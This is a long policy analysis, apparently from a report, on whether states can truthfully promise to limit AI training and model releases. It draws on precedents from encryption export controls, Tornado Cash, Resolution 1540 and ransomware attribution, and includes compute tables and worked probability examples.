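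One part has been in force since October 16. A company that wants to export anything on the draft list must first register with the ministry, and must judge for itself whether its technology is on the list. JT&N count a license to use weights abroad among the exports that need registration, and warn that the promised easier treatment of open-source releases is not yet law. According to an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered, published models and licensed them abroad by October 22, as reported in etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) and Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026).

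Some Chinese AI companies became more careful before a proposed export ban was final. The ban would cover AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent removed cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The proposal may also have influenced Alibaba's decision not to publish the weights of its newest flagship model, though Alibaba can charge more for a model that customers cannot run themselves.

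None of this is aimed at small developers. Hardly any of them could train a model above the thresholds, and China's 2023 regulation on generative AI services does not apply to companies and universities that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public.

### Encryption software in the 1990s

Until late 1996, American law classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a license from the State Department. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote PGP, a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Others put it on the internet, and it soon reached users abroad. Federal investigators pursued Zimmermann for about three years, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press printed the source code as a book because the export rules did not restrict books. Supporters later took the printed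 code of a newer version to Europe, scanned it and rebuilt the program there.

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, a short encryption program he had written. Officials told him he needed an arms exporter's license. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), two of three appeals judges agreed that the licensing rules were unconstitutional, because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and did not provide for court review. The two judges stressed that much software is not expressive and that their ruling was narrow.

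That ruling left no binding precedent about source code, let alone weights. The appeals court withdrew it a few months later to rehear the case before more judges. In January 2000 the government relaxed its rules so that people could publish encryption source code online after notifying it, and the appeals court sent the case back to the lower court without a new decision. A judge dismissed the case in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce what remained of the rules against Bernstein.

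The controls did work on companies for most of a decade. Netscape and Microsoft gave foreign customers browsers with short, 40-bit encryption keys, and in 1995 a researcher in France broke one of these keys in eight days. The government could delay strong encryption in products that millions of people used, but it could not keep a program of a few thousand lines inside the country, and it punished neither Zimmermann nor Bernstein.

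Until weights are published, they are easier to control than PGP was in one respect. Only an organization with a large cluster can train a model like Kimi K3, whereas a single programmer could write PGP at home, so stopping one company would not have prevented another programmer from writing something similar.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a mixer. People deposit cryptocurrency in a common pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, and outsiders can hardly tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev launched it in 2019 on the Ethereum blockchain, as a set of small programs that the network's computers run automatically. In 2020 they gave up the ability to change the main pools, so nobody, including them, could switch those pools off.

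In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the mixer, including $455 million that North Korean hackers had stolen. Companies reacted within hours or days. GitHub, the main website for sharing code, removed the project and suspended the developers' accounts. Circle, which issues a digital dollar, froze the funds at the listed addresses, and firms that connect ordinary users to Ethereum blocked requests to the mixer. Use fell sharply but never stopped, because anyone who knew how could still send a transaction directly to the mixer's pools. A professor at Johns Hopkins University put the code back online for teaching, and the Treasury confirmed that Americans could copy, publish and discuss it.

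Six Tornado Cash users sued over the sanctions, and in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (November 2024), the Fifth Circuit appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law lets the government block the property of foreigners. The court reasoned that Tornado Cash's unchangeable pools were not property, because nobody can own a program that nobody can change or stop others from using. It added that the North Korean hackers could still use the pools despite the sanctions. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

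Governments had more success against the developers than against the program. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering, rejecting his defense that he no longer controlled the pools. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. American prosecutors also charged Semenov, but had not arrested him by the time of the verdict. The case against Storm rested largely on the business around the code, including a website he and his partners ran and a token they profited from.

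| | Encryption software | Tornado Cash |
|---|---|---|
| What the government could stop | Strong encryption in exported commercial products | The website, access through large companies, some payments |
| Whom it could punish | Companies that exported without a license; in the end neither Zimmermann nor Bernstein | Two of the three developers |
| What kept running | PGP, in America and abroad | The pools on Ethereum |

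Bittensor would have trouble using the Fifth Circuit's argument. Two of its three key holders can change the software that runs it, so a court could well find that somebody controls it. The argument would become stronger if the foundation dissolves and the network's rules become unchangeable. American sanctions could then fail against the software, but prosecutors could still pursue the people who built it.

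A training run is also easier to interrupt than a mixer. The Tornado Cash pools need no maintenance, and Ethereum's computers run them alongside other programs for a small fee. Training needs expensive chips running for weeks, someone to select the useful contributions and, on Bittensor, a token that participants can sell. If a government scared off the exchanges that trade the token and Cloudflare, which stored the participants' updates, it would damage a training run more than the Treasury damaged the mixer. But a finished model needs even less upkeep than the pools.

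### What the law can reach

The law works best where an act passes through an organization that has something to lose.

| Act | Whom a government can give an order to | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A company's release of weights | The company, before the upload | In the United States, possibly the First Amendment |
| Hosting | Websites that store the files, cloud companies that run the model | Hosts in other countries |
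| Payment | Exchanges, banks, companies that issue digital money | Exchanges in other countries |
| Copying | Each person who has a copy | Nobody knows who they are |
| Private modification | The person who does it | Nobody else sees it |
| Anonymous contribution to a pool | The organizer, if there is one | The contributors' identities and locations |

A company's release of its weights is the easiest of these acts to stop, but the legal difficulty differs by country. The Chinese ministry could refuse a filing immediately. The European Commission can fine a provider that neglects its duties, but it has no general power to approve releases in advance. The American government would probably have to defend an order in court and might lose.

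Orders to hosts take effect quickly, as GitHub's reaction in 2022 showed. They keep a model away from people who would not look elsewhere and from companies that want to obey the law, but they do not remove it from circulation. When Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to selected researchers in February 2023, somebody leaked them within about a week. Meta sent takedown notices to several sites, but the file continued to spread through BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from each other.

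Governments can sometimes trace anonymous contributors through payments. Many exchanges check their customers' identities, so a participant who sells tokens for dollars may leave a record there. Financial law therefore works best on the paid networks that could attract the most chips. It mostly can't reach small groups of unpaid enthusiasts, who leave no payment records.

A legislature could make it a crime to copy a forbidden model or fine-tune it at home, but police would learn of offenses mainly by accident, from informants, or after somebody had used the model to do harm. A few convictions might still discourage others, especially people with a career to lose, such as academics and start-up founders. The arrests in the Tornado Cash case, for example, gave programmers a good reason to hesitate before launching a cryptocurrency mixer. Convictions would not deter people who are confident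 that nobody will find them, or who live in a country that does not enforce the rule.

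## What a state could truthfully promise

A government cannot prosecute people it never finds, so it has to be careful about what it promises other governments about its citizens' conduct. It can promise that something will not happen, that it will take certain steps against it, that it will keep the laws and staff needed to act, or that it will report what it discovers. The table gives a sample treaty sentence for each promise.

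| Promise | Sample treaty sentence | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Result | "Nobody on a Party's territory shall train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP." | A single such run, even if the government did everything it could |
| Conduct | "Each Party shall make such training a crime and investigate every credible report of it." | A missing law or an ignored report, even if nobody trains anything |
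| Capacity | "Each Party shall maintain an agency with at least 50 qualified inspectors and the legal power to enter any site that holds AI chips." | Repeal of the power, or a budget cut that leaves 20 posts empty |
| Disclosure | "Each Party shall notify the others within 72 hours of learning of such a run on its territory." | Silence about a run that the government knows of |

The last three promises concern only what the government does, so it can keep them if it wants to. But each is weak alone. A government could investigate every report and find nothing because it employs nobody who understands AI training. If it promised only disclosure, it would have a reason not to look, since it can't disclose a training run it never noticed.

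### The promise in MIRI's draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents MIRI's draft agreement with a commentary. The draft begins by promising a result. Under Article I, each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of artificial superintelligence within its borders and jurisdiction. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A government can prohibit this development by passing a law, but it has prevented it only if nobody there develops superintelligence.

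Article II makes the promise much broader by treating any unauthorized training above the agreement's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. If students secretly trained a model with slightly more than 10^24 FLOP, their country would have failed to prevent what it promised to prevent, even though the run would have needed less than a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, which anybody can download.

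Other articles contain more modest promises. The parties promise conduct when they undertake to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and aggregation of small numbers of AI chips, and disclosure when they undertake to report any run they discover above the limits. They must also halt such a run. A government could report a pooled run with members in a dozen countries, but it could halt only the part on its own territory.

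A court might read "prevents" more leniently than the word suggests. The parties to the Genocide Convention promised to prevent genocide, and in 2007 the International Court of Justice held that this required them to use all means reasonably available, but not to succeed. It still ruled against Serbia, which had done nothing to stop the massacre at Srebrenica. But Scher and colleagues seem to intend a stricter promise. They explain that Article I has to be stronger than its model in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because nobody can be allowed to build a superintelligence even once.

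### The argument that no state can guarantee a result

A simple argument suggests that no government could honestly sign Article I:

1. To guarantee that nobody breaks a limit, a state needs the power to find and stop everyone who is able to break it.
2. No state can find and stop all of these people.
3. So no state can guarantee that nobody will break the limit.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but both are open to question.

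The first premise is true of a guarantee in the strict sense. Many people who could break a limit will never want to, but a government that relies on this is making a prediction. Other governments may still accept a prediction if the remaining risk is low enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) recommends a similar standard for monitoring equipment, which does not have to be impossible to tamper with as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors would find. Ansari compares this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which tries to notice in time if a country diverts enough plutonium for a bomb, an amount it puts at 8 kilograms, and does not try to account for every gram.

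How low the risk can be depends on how many people are able to break the limit. Suppose there are n of them, and each has the same independent chance p of breaking it in a given year without the government stopping them. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If ten such people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of committing a violation in a given year, the risk of at least one violation is about 1 percent a year. With ten thousand people, a violation is almost certain. To keep the risk at 1 percent, the government would have to reduce each person's chance to one in a million. The formula is only an illustration, because real people differ and work in groups. Still, a government could plausibly watch ten companies closely enough, but it could hardly make ten thousand strangers that reliable.

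Governments also have to decide what risk they can accept, which depends on how much harm one violation would do. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence could cause human extinction, so they would accept very little risk of one. They would have less reason to fear a single training run just above 10^24 FLOP, because they deliberately set that limit below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous. A state could therefore fail to keep everyone below the limit and still prevent a catastrophe. Article II does not distinguish between failing to enforce the limit and failing to prevent a catastrophe.

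### Who has the computing power to break a limit

The second premise may be false if the people who are hardest to find have too few chips. MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, bans further training of existing models above 10^23, and requires approval for any run above 10^22. It also requires owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in declared and monitored facilities. The table shows how long developers would need to reach each training limit. It assumes that the first three run their chips at 40 percent of peak speed and that the two pools maintain the average speed of their actual runs.

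| Developer | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with four RTX 3090 graphics cards | 2.8 years | 28 years | 280 years |
| University lab with eight A100s | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years |
| Owner of 16 H100s | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| The pool that trained Pluralis-8B | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years |
| The pool that trained Covenant-72B | 2 days | 17 days | 5.5 months |

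At 10^24 FLOP, the reply to the second premise is fairly good. Hobbyists at home are the hardest to find, but they would need centuries to do that much computation. Covenant-72B's pool could do it in less than half a year, but most of its participants had eight B200 chips each. Eight B200s are about as fast as 18 H100s, so MIRI's draft would have required each of these participants to register even if they hadn't joined a pool.

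But somebody could evade the rule on chips. Ten groups with 16 H100s each, roughly $5 million worth of chips in total, could train a model together over the internet and reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months. The draft forbids this because it counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but an inspector at any one site would see a legal number of chips. About 1,400 contributed home computers, working at the speed of those in Pluralis-8B's pool, could also reach 10^24 FLOP in a year. For now, such a pool would need an organizer, whom a government might be able to stop.

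The two lower limits are easier to break. An owner of 16 H100s, who does not have to register them, could exceed the limit on further training of an existing model in six months. The same owner could pass 10^22 FLOP in less than three weeks. (Scher and colleagues give about one week, assuming the chips run at close to peak speed.) A government would learn of this only if it tracked who buys small numbers of chips or somebody told it.

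Higher limits are much easier to guarantee. Even spread over nine months, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 1,000 H100s, and a run of 10^26 needs ten times as many. A competent government could find every cluster of that size on its territory. So the second premise is false for a limit of 10^26 today, doubtful for 10^24 and true for 10^22. But a higher limit is also less useful, because it lets people train more dangerous models.

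The answer also changes over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a limit has to fall just as fast to keep the same models out of reach. After five years, the limit equivalent to today's 10^24 FLOP would be about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. The owner of 16 H100s would reach it in a week, and the hobbyist with four old graphics cards in a little over a year. Two years later, the limit would be low enough for the hobbyist to reach in 47 days. By then the second premise would be true of any limit low enough to keep those models out of reach.

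### What governments can control

Milton Mueller, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology who studies internet governance, thinks the whole undertaking is misconceived. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he argues that what people call AI is really a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software, and he rejects "AI" as a useful name for something to govern. In *It's Just Distributed Computing*, he traces machine learning back to the first digital computers and describes it as a general function of computing. If he is right, nobody can regulate AI without regulating computers in general. He therefore expects proposals to govern AI to be either infeasible or extraordinarily centralizing, which he thinks could backfire on their proponents.

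Mueller's argument is strongest for low limits. A rule that has to stop a hobbyist from training a model on four graphics cards must cover home computers, since the same cards run games. The argument is weaker for a limit of 10^25 FLOP, because hardly anybody has a thousand H100s for another purpose. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they base their draft on how much computing power someone has in one place or network. That works as long as dangerous training needs far more computing power than ordinary people own.

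Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House on AI, doubted in late 2024 that this would last. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that a fixed threshold covers more small developers as computing gets cheaper. If the government raises the threshold to spare them, it misses dangerous models, because developers also learn to do more with less computing. Ball gives the example of models with 8 billion weights that matched the original GPT-4 on important tests 18 months after its release. He adds that people who know the threshold for identity checks at data centers can avoid the checks by dividing a run among three or four facilities and staying below the threshold at each.

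Ball also fears that governments would drive AI development underground, as happened with drugs. This would make it harder for a state to keep a promise to disclose. Covenant AI and Pluralis described their training runs in detail, so any government can read about them. If such runs became a crime, the organizers would stop publishing, and the government would know less about what people on its territory could do. But a secret pool would have trouble recruiting strangers, and Ball thought people were unlikely ever to train models on millions of home devices. He thinks compute thresholds are good enough for getting the largest companies to talk to the government, and would rather see the state prepare for AI that it doesn't control.

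Scher and colleagues reply that preparation will not be enough, because some attacks may be too cheap to carry out and too hard to defend against. They believe their plan would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today", but that advances in AI could make it less effective. The plan limits both chips and research. On the forum LessWrong, the MIRI Technical Governance Team explains that the countries that control the supply of advanced chips could deny them to everyone else, and that old chips outside the agreement would gradually wear out. The plan would forbid researchers to fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world, and they could face arrest even if they moved to a country outside the agreement. The team claims that these measures would let members deter, detect and disrupt dangerous projects, but admits that a pause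 without worldwide coverage cannot completely remove the risk.

The plan needs the research ban because compute requirements are falling. If the ban slowed the decline from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the hobbyist would need about 13 and a half years, rather than five, to get within reach of what 10^24 FLOP can do today. But a single discovery could undo much of that delay. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. The ban would have to prevent every such discovery, or at least keep it secret.

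MIRI's plan is more convincing as a way to gain time than as a basis for a permanent promise of result, and that time has begun to run out. At the threefold rate, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100-equivalents to about five within a year of the draft to give the same assurance. Better chips would help, but Ansari cites an estimate that chips which can measure their own use need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become widespread, or five and a half to eight years in total. Without a slowdown in research, ordinary graphics cards could be a concern before the new chips were common, and the meters in new data-center chips would not cover the cards people already had.

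### The cost to privacy and research

To guarantee a low limit, a government would have to know what every sufficiently fast computer on its territory was doing. It could require owners to install monitoring software, and send the police when the software detected a suspicious pattern. Ansari mentions programs that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy in data centers where nobody was trying to evade detection. If such a program wrongly flagged 5 percent of the computers that were not training AI, it would flag 50,000 of every million. Most of the people it correctly identified as training AI would also be innocent, because training a small model would still be legal. Anyone who wanted to break the limit could disconnect the computer.

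The government could instead require manufacturers to build limits into graphics cards. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021 to keep cryptocurrency miners from buying up its gaming cards. It designed the RTX 3060 to detect when it was being used to mine Ether, a popular cryptocurrency, and to cut the mining speed in half. A few weeks later, Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit, and by the following year programmers had found ways to remove it from most of the affected cards. A hobbyist with a forbidden model would have the same advantage as the miners, who only had to restore the speed of a card they already owned.

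Scher and colleagues do not propose either measure. They write that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". Without such monitoring, no state can guarantee a limit that people can break with home computers. Their draft lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents and relies on the research ban to keep small numbers of chips harmless.

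The draft would still become more intrusive if its limits had to fall. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP in person before it began, and the agreement's technical staff could inspect all the code and training data, with safeguards against copying. The hospital group that fine-tunes DeepSeek-V3 uses about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, so today it would need no approval. If the limit fell threefold each year, the hospital's afternoon of fine-tuning would exceed it after a little more than seven years. Foreign inspectors would then have to approve the project and could ask to see patients' records.

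The restrictions would affect researchers sooner. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models, and governments would check on them through interviews, informants and intelligence services. Far more people own a fast computer, but the restrictions on these researchers would be severe. Academics would be badly affected because most have few chips, so many study how to get better results with less compute, which is the kind of progress the ban is meant to stop. The ban also covers research that makes the agreement harder to verify, presumably including better ways of training over slow connections. Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea" and want to exempt specialized work, such as medical AI and self-driving cars. In the United States, a ban on publishing research would also have to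 comply with the First Amendment.

They acknowledge that governments could abuse the powers in their draft, but argue that superintelligence would be worse for freedom, since perhaps one to ten people would control it. Whether this justifies the draft depends mostly on how close superintelligence is and whether the agreement would prevent it. The argument is much weaker when applied to monitoring home computers. If a government already watched the large clusters, searching homes would add only the last part of a guarantee, and would require new powers over nearly everybody.

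### A precedent for promising less

Governments already have duties concerning weapons that private groups might build. In early 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear program, confessed on television that he had sold nuclear technology abroad. That April, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from "non-State actors", people and organizations that act without a state's authority. The Council used its power to bind every UN member, so no country had to sign a treaty first.

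The resolution has three main requirements. States must not support private groups that try to obtain these weapons. They must adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" against making, owning, moving or financing them. And they must control the relevant materials, including by accounting for them, guarding them, and checking borders and exports. The resolution also asks states to report what they have done, and invites richer countries to help those that lack the laws, experience or money to comply.

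These are promises about a state's own conduct and capacity, with some disclosure. They do not require a state to guarantee that nobody on its territory will ever make a chemical weapon. Investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found that Islamic State used mustard gas in the Syrian town of Marea in August 2015. The attack alone did not put any government in breach of Resolution 1540. Showing a breach would have required identifying a law or control that a government had failed to put in place.

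It is hard to tell how well states have complied. In March 2022, when the resolution was almost 18 years old, the chair of the UN 1540 Committee, which oversees it, reported that states had made significant progress but that "gaps remain", and called full implementation a long-term task. The Council had originally set up the committee for no more than two years. The committee records each country's laws and controls in its *1540 Matrices*, but these carry a warning that they are not a tool for measuring compliance, and a law they list may not be enforced.

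Resolution 1540 shows that states will accept duties about people they can't fully control if they can perform those duties. But the Council did not define "effective", so a government with a weak law can claim to have done enough. An AI agreement could be more exact, for example by specifying how many inspectors a country needs and how soon they must look into a report. Like the resolution, it could also offer help, since a small country may have a few thousand AI chips and nobody who knows how to inspect them.

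The controls over materials such as uranium would work better for chips than for models. A government can count and guard chips, but not the copies of a published model. Scher and colleagues admit that it is not feasible to stop people from using models whose weights are already public. Their draft limits only how much further people may train those models.

### What governments could promise now

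Today a government could truthfully make a promise of result for a high compute limit and promises of conduct, capacity and disclosure for lower ones. For example, it might guarantee that nobody on its territory will train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and undertake to investigate and report any run above 10^24 FLOP. The guarantee would need an expiry date, because if the largest pooled run keeps growing fivefold a year, it will pass 10^25 FLOP in about two years, and the government might then be unable to keep its promise.

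The United States and China have started to discuss commitments of this kind. During the Beijing summit in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a protocol for best practices to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes him as wanting to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". That would be a promise about results, whereas a protocol for best practices covers only conduct. A government might be able to keep such a promise for models that stay on a company's servers, if the company's security is good enough, but not for published models such as Kimi K3. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise refers to cases of misuse that neither government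 can contain alone.

The United States and China came closer to promising disclosure in September, when they agreed to set up a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their parallel statements. The American one refers to "SI incidents", for superintelligence, and the Chinese one to "AI incidents". The quoted passages do not define an incident, set a deadline or require either side to report one. A government could therefore stay silent about a forbidden training run without breaking its word. The channel was still an aim in November, when Bessent listed it among the goals of talks in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

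Neither government is ready to make strong promises about its capacity. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both countries the people who know most about testing models often have no authority, while the officials with authority lack the specialized staff to test the most advanced ones. At least nine US agencies and offices have some part in the work, and none is clearly in charge. But a government can solve this by hiring people and giving one agency the necessary powers.

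## How other states could tell inability from toleration

Suppose a government learns that someone in another country has trained a model above an agreement's limit. The authorities there may have tried to stop the project and failed, known about it and done nothing, or secretly paid for it. If the country promised only to try to prevent such training, it has kept its word in the first case and broken it in the other two.

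All three cases can look the same from abroad. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that satellites and spies can show roughly how much computing infrastructure a state is building, but can't reliably show what the computers are doing. Other governments therefore have to judge a state largely by how it behaves once they ask about a project.

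### Healey's scale

Governments have had the same problem with cyberattacks for decades. Investigators usually start from the attacking machines and try to trace them to a person, which rarely succeeds because people can easily stay anonymous online. In *Beyond Attribution*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Healey (2012) argued that officials often need to know who is to blame more than who carried out the attack. He proposed starting with the country and asking how far its government was involved. His scale of government involvement has ten levels, which the right-hand column of the table adapts to AI.

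| Level | The government's part in a cyberattack | A comparable AI project |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prohibited | It helps to stop the attack | Police close the project after a tip |
| 2. Prohibited but inadequate | It cooperates but cannot stop the attack | Police look for a pool's anonymous members and find a few |
| 3. Ignored | It knows and does nothing | A ministry files the warnings away |
| 4. Encouraged | It encourages the attackers as a matter of policy | Ministers praise developers who defy the limit |
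| 5. Shaped | It gives the attackers some support | A state-owned company rents them chips cheaply |
| 6. Coordinated | It suggests details, such as targets | An official suggests what the model should learn |
| 7. Ordered | It directs outsiders to attack | A ministry hires a start-up to train the model |
| 8. Rogue-conducted | Some of its own forces attack without permission | An army laboratory trains the model in secret from the government |
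| 9. Executed | Its own forces attack on its orders | A government laboratory trains the model |
| 10. Integrated | Its forces and outsiders attack together | A government laboratory and a private pool share one run |

Here are three invented cases. In country A, about 200 people contribute home computers to a pool whose organizer is unknown. The government has banned the pool, blocked its website and found nine of the contributors, which puts country A at level 2. In country B, a start-up is training a model on 500 H100s in a former warehouse, enough to pass 10^24 FLOP in two months. Another government has written to the responsible ministry twice and received a polite acknowledgment each time. Country B appears to be at level 3. In country C, a volunteer network pays a state-owned company a tenth of the usual price for chips, and an official has told the organizers which skills he would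 like the model to have. Country C is at level 5 or 6.

Country B is the hardest to classify. If nobody in its ministry understands AI training, the officials may not have known what to do with the letters, and B would be closer to level 2.

### Unwilling and unable states in law

International lawyers distinguish between states that are unwilling to stop a private group and states that are unable to. In *Police Your Own*, Strasberg and Gherezghiher (2025) apply this distinction to countermeasures against hacking. Countermeasures are acts that would normally break international law but that a state may use to make another state comply with it. They must be proportionate and reversible, and they must not involve force. Strasberg and Gherezghiher would direct them at the host state's government if it is unwilling to act, and at the hackers if it is unable to. In the AI cases, other states might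 stop delivering chips they had promised to country B, whose government is unwilling to act. In country A, whose government is unable to, they might disable the pool's servers and take no measures against the government.

Strasberg and Gherezghiher concede that countermeasures against private groups are controversial. They justify them by arguing that even an unable state has broken its duty to control its territory. But they also call this duty an obligation of conduct, which requires a state to make an effort rather than to succeed, and country A did what it could. If negotiators want an AI agreement to allow such measures, they would do better to have its members consent to them in advance. The agreement could also specify who may respond, since a forbidden training run injures no particular state until somebody misuses the model. Even then, countries disagree about whether other states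 may take countermeasures on behalf of the injured one. Estonia and several others think they may, while France and Canada do not.

To decide whether a state is unwilling or unable, Strasberg and Gherezghiher draw on six factors that the legal scholar Ashley Deeks proposed in 2012 for armed groups. Three apply easily to AI: whether other states have asked the host to act and given it time, how much control it has over its territory, and how it behaved in earlier dealings. The first matters because a state that has been formally notified can't claim it didn't know. The United States told the UN in 2021 that a state must take reasonable steps once it is notified of harmful cyber activity on its territory, and China's position is that no state should *knowingly* allow such activity.

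A state's control over a developer depends on the developer as well as on the state. The Chinese government could not credibly claim that it was unable to stop Moonshot, but the same claim would be more credible about Chinese contributors to an anonymous pool.

### What governments inferred about ransomware groups

Many ransomware groups, which encrypt companies' files and demand money to restore them, work from Russia, and Western governments have spent years trying to work out how involved the Russian state is. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, some people describe Russia's attitude as "tacit support", roughly Healey's level 3, but some cases go further. In 2017 the United States charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, with directing criminal hackers to break into Yahoo accounts, which would be level 7. The American and British governments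 later sanctioned Vitaly Kovalev, a senior member of the Trickbot group, and said he had a relationship with Russian intelligence.

*Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), a report by the American security company Recorded Future, describes the signs behind such conclusions. Members of Trickbot and the closely related group Conti discussed their contacts with Russian intelligence in chats that later leaked. Many groups forbid attacks on targets in Russia and neighboring countries. In May 2025, Germany had four Trickbot members, including Kovalev, added to the EU's list of most wanted fugitives. By October, Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against them.

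A government can hardly claim that it is unable to find a registered company with an office. *US indicts Russians alleged to be at center of major cybercrime network* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes one such company, Media Land, which is accused of renting servers to ransomware gangs from a corporate office in St. Petersburg. In July 2026 the United States indicted three people whom Western police had tracked for years, and an FBI official thought the company was probably still shielding criminals.

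Russia did act sometimes. Recorded Future lists eight Russian enforcement events between July 2024 and June 2025. The largest concerned Cryptex, a currency exchange, and UAPS, a payment service, both suspected of laundering criminals' money. About a week after American and European authorities seized their servers, Russian investigators announced nearly 100 arrests and the seizure of $16 million in rubles. Recorded Future infers that Russian authorities had been watching the services for some time, because a week is too short to prepare such a large operation. If so, the speed of the arrests is evidence that Russia could have acted earlier.

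The courts were often lenient. In June 2025 a court convicted four members of the group REvil but released them because they had served their sentences while awaiting trial. But Recorded Future's list leaves out four other members, whom a Russian court sentenced to between four and a half and six years in October 2024. Recorded Future sells intelligence about such threats, and it treats the events as indicators rather than proof. The evidence for toleration is stronger for particular people, such as Kovalev, than for Russian ransomware groups in general.

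Ukraine behaved differently in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Ukraine arrests key members of ransomware gang that extorted $40.5 million* (2026) reports that Ukrainian police investigated a gang with the FBI for more than two years, then searched 66 places at once, with American officers taking part. Some of the gang's members had belonged to Conti. The police detained only four suspects, although the gang had at least 27 members in several countries. A willing government may therefore leave most of a group at large, just as a tolerant one does. Ukraine differed more clearly from a tolerant state in letting foreign police see the investigation from the inside. However, it also had a strong political reason to please the United States, so its cooperation does not show how a less dependent state would behave.

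When a host state won't cooperate, other governments can sometimes wait for suspects to travel and have them arrested abroad. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026) reports three such cases in about three months. But Eckel's *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand* describes arrests of Russian hackers abroad as relatively rare these days.

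Toleration would be harder to recognize in AI than in ransomware. Ransomware victims complain, and the groups committed hundreds of crimes, so governments could observe Russia's response many times. A forbidden training run may have no victims and may happen only once. Even with ransomware, much of the best evidence about Conti came from leaked chats, which other governments could not have counted on.

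### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much a single act should change another government's opinion. All the numbers here are invented. Before asking any questions, the government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the host state backs the project. It then asks to inspect the site. It expects a state that backs the project to refuse 80 percent of the time, and a state that doesn't to refuse 20 percent of the time. If the host refuses, the chance that it backs the project becomes

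(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 31 percent.

Suppose instead that the host promptly closes the project, which a backer would do 20 percent of the time and another state 70 percent of the time. The chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.02 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 3 percent.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate (the prior).

| Chance of backing before the act | After a refused inspection | After prompt closure |
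|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 4 percent | 0.3 percent |
| 10 percent | 31 percent | 3 percent |
| 30 percent | 63 percent | 11 percent |
| 50 percent | 80 percent | 22 percent |

Two governments can therefore see the same refusal and disagree about it in good faith. An ally that initially put the chance of guilt at 1 percent would still think the host almost certainly innocent, while a rival that started at 50 percent would be fairly sure of its guilt. A government that now puts the chance at 31 percent has good reason to press for a visit but much less reason to impose sanctions, since the host would be innocent in more than two cases out of three.

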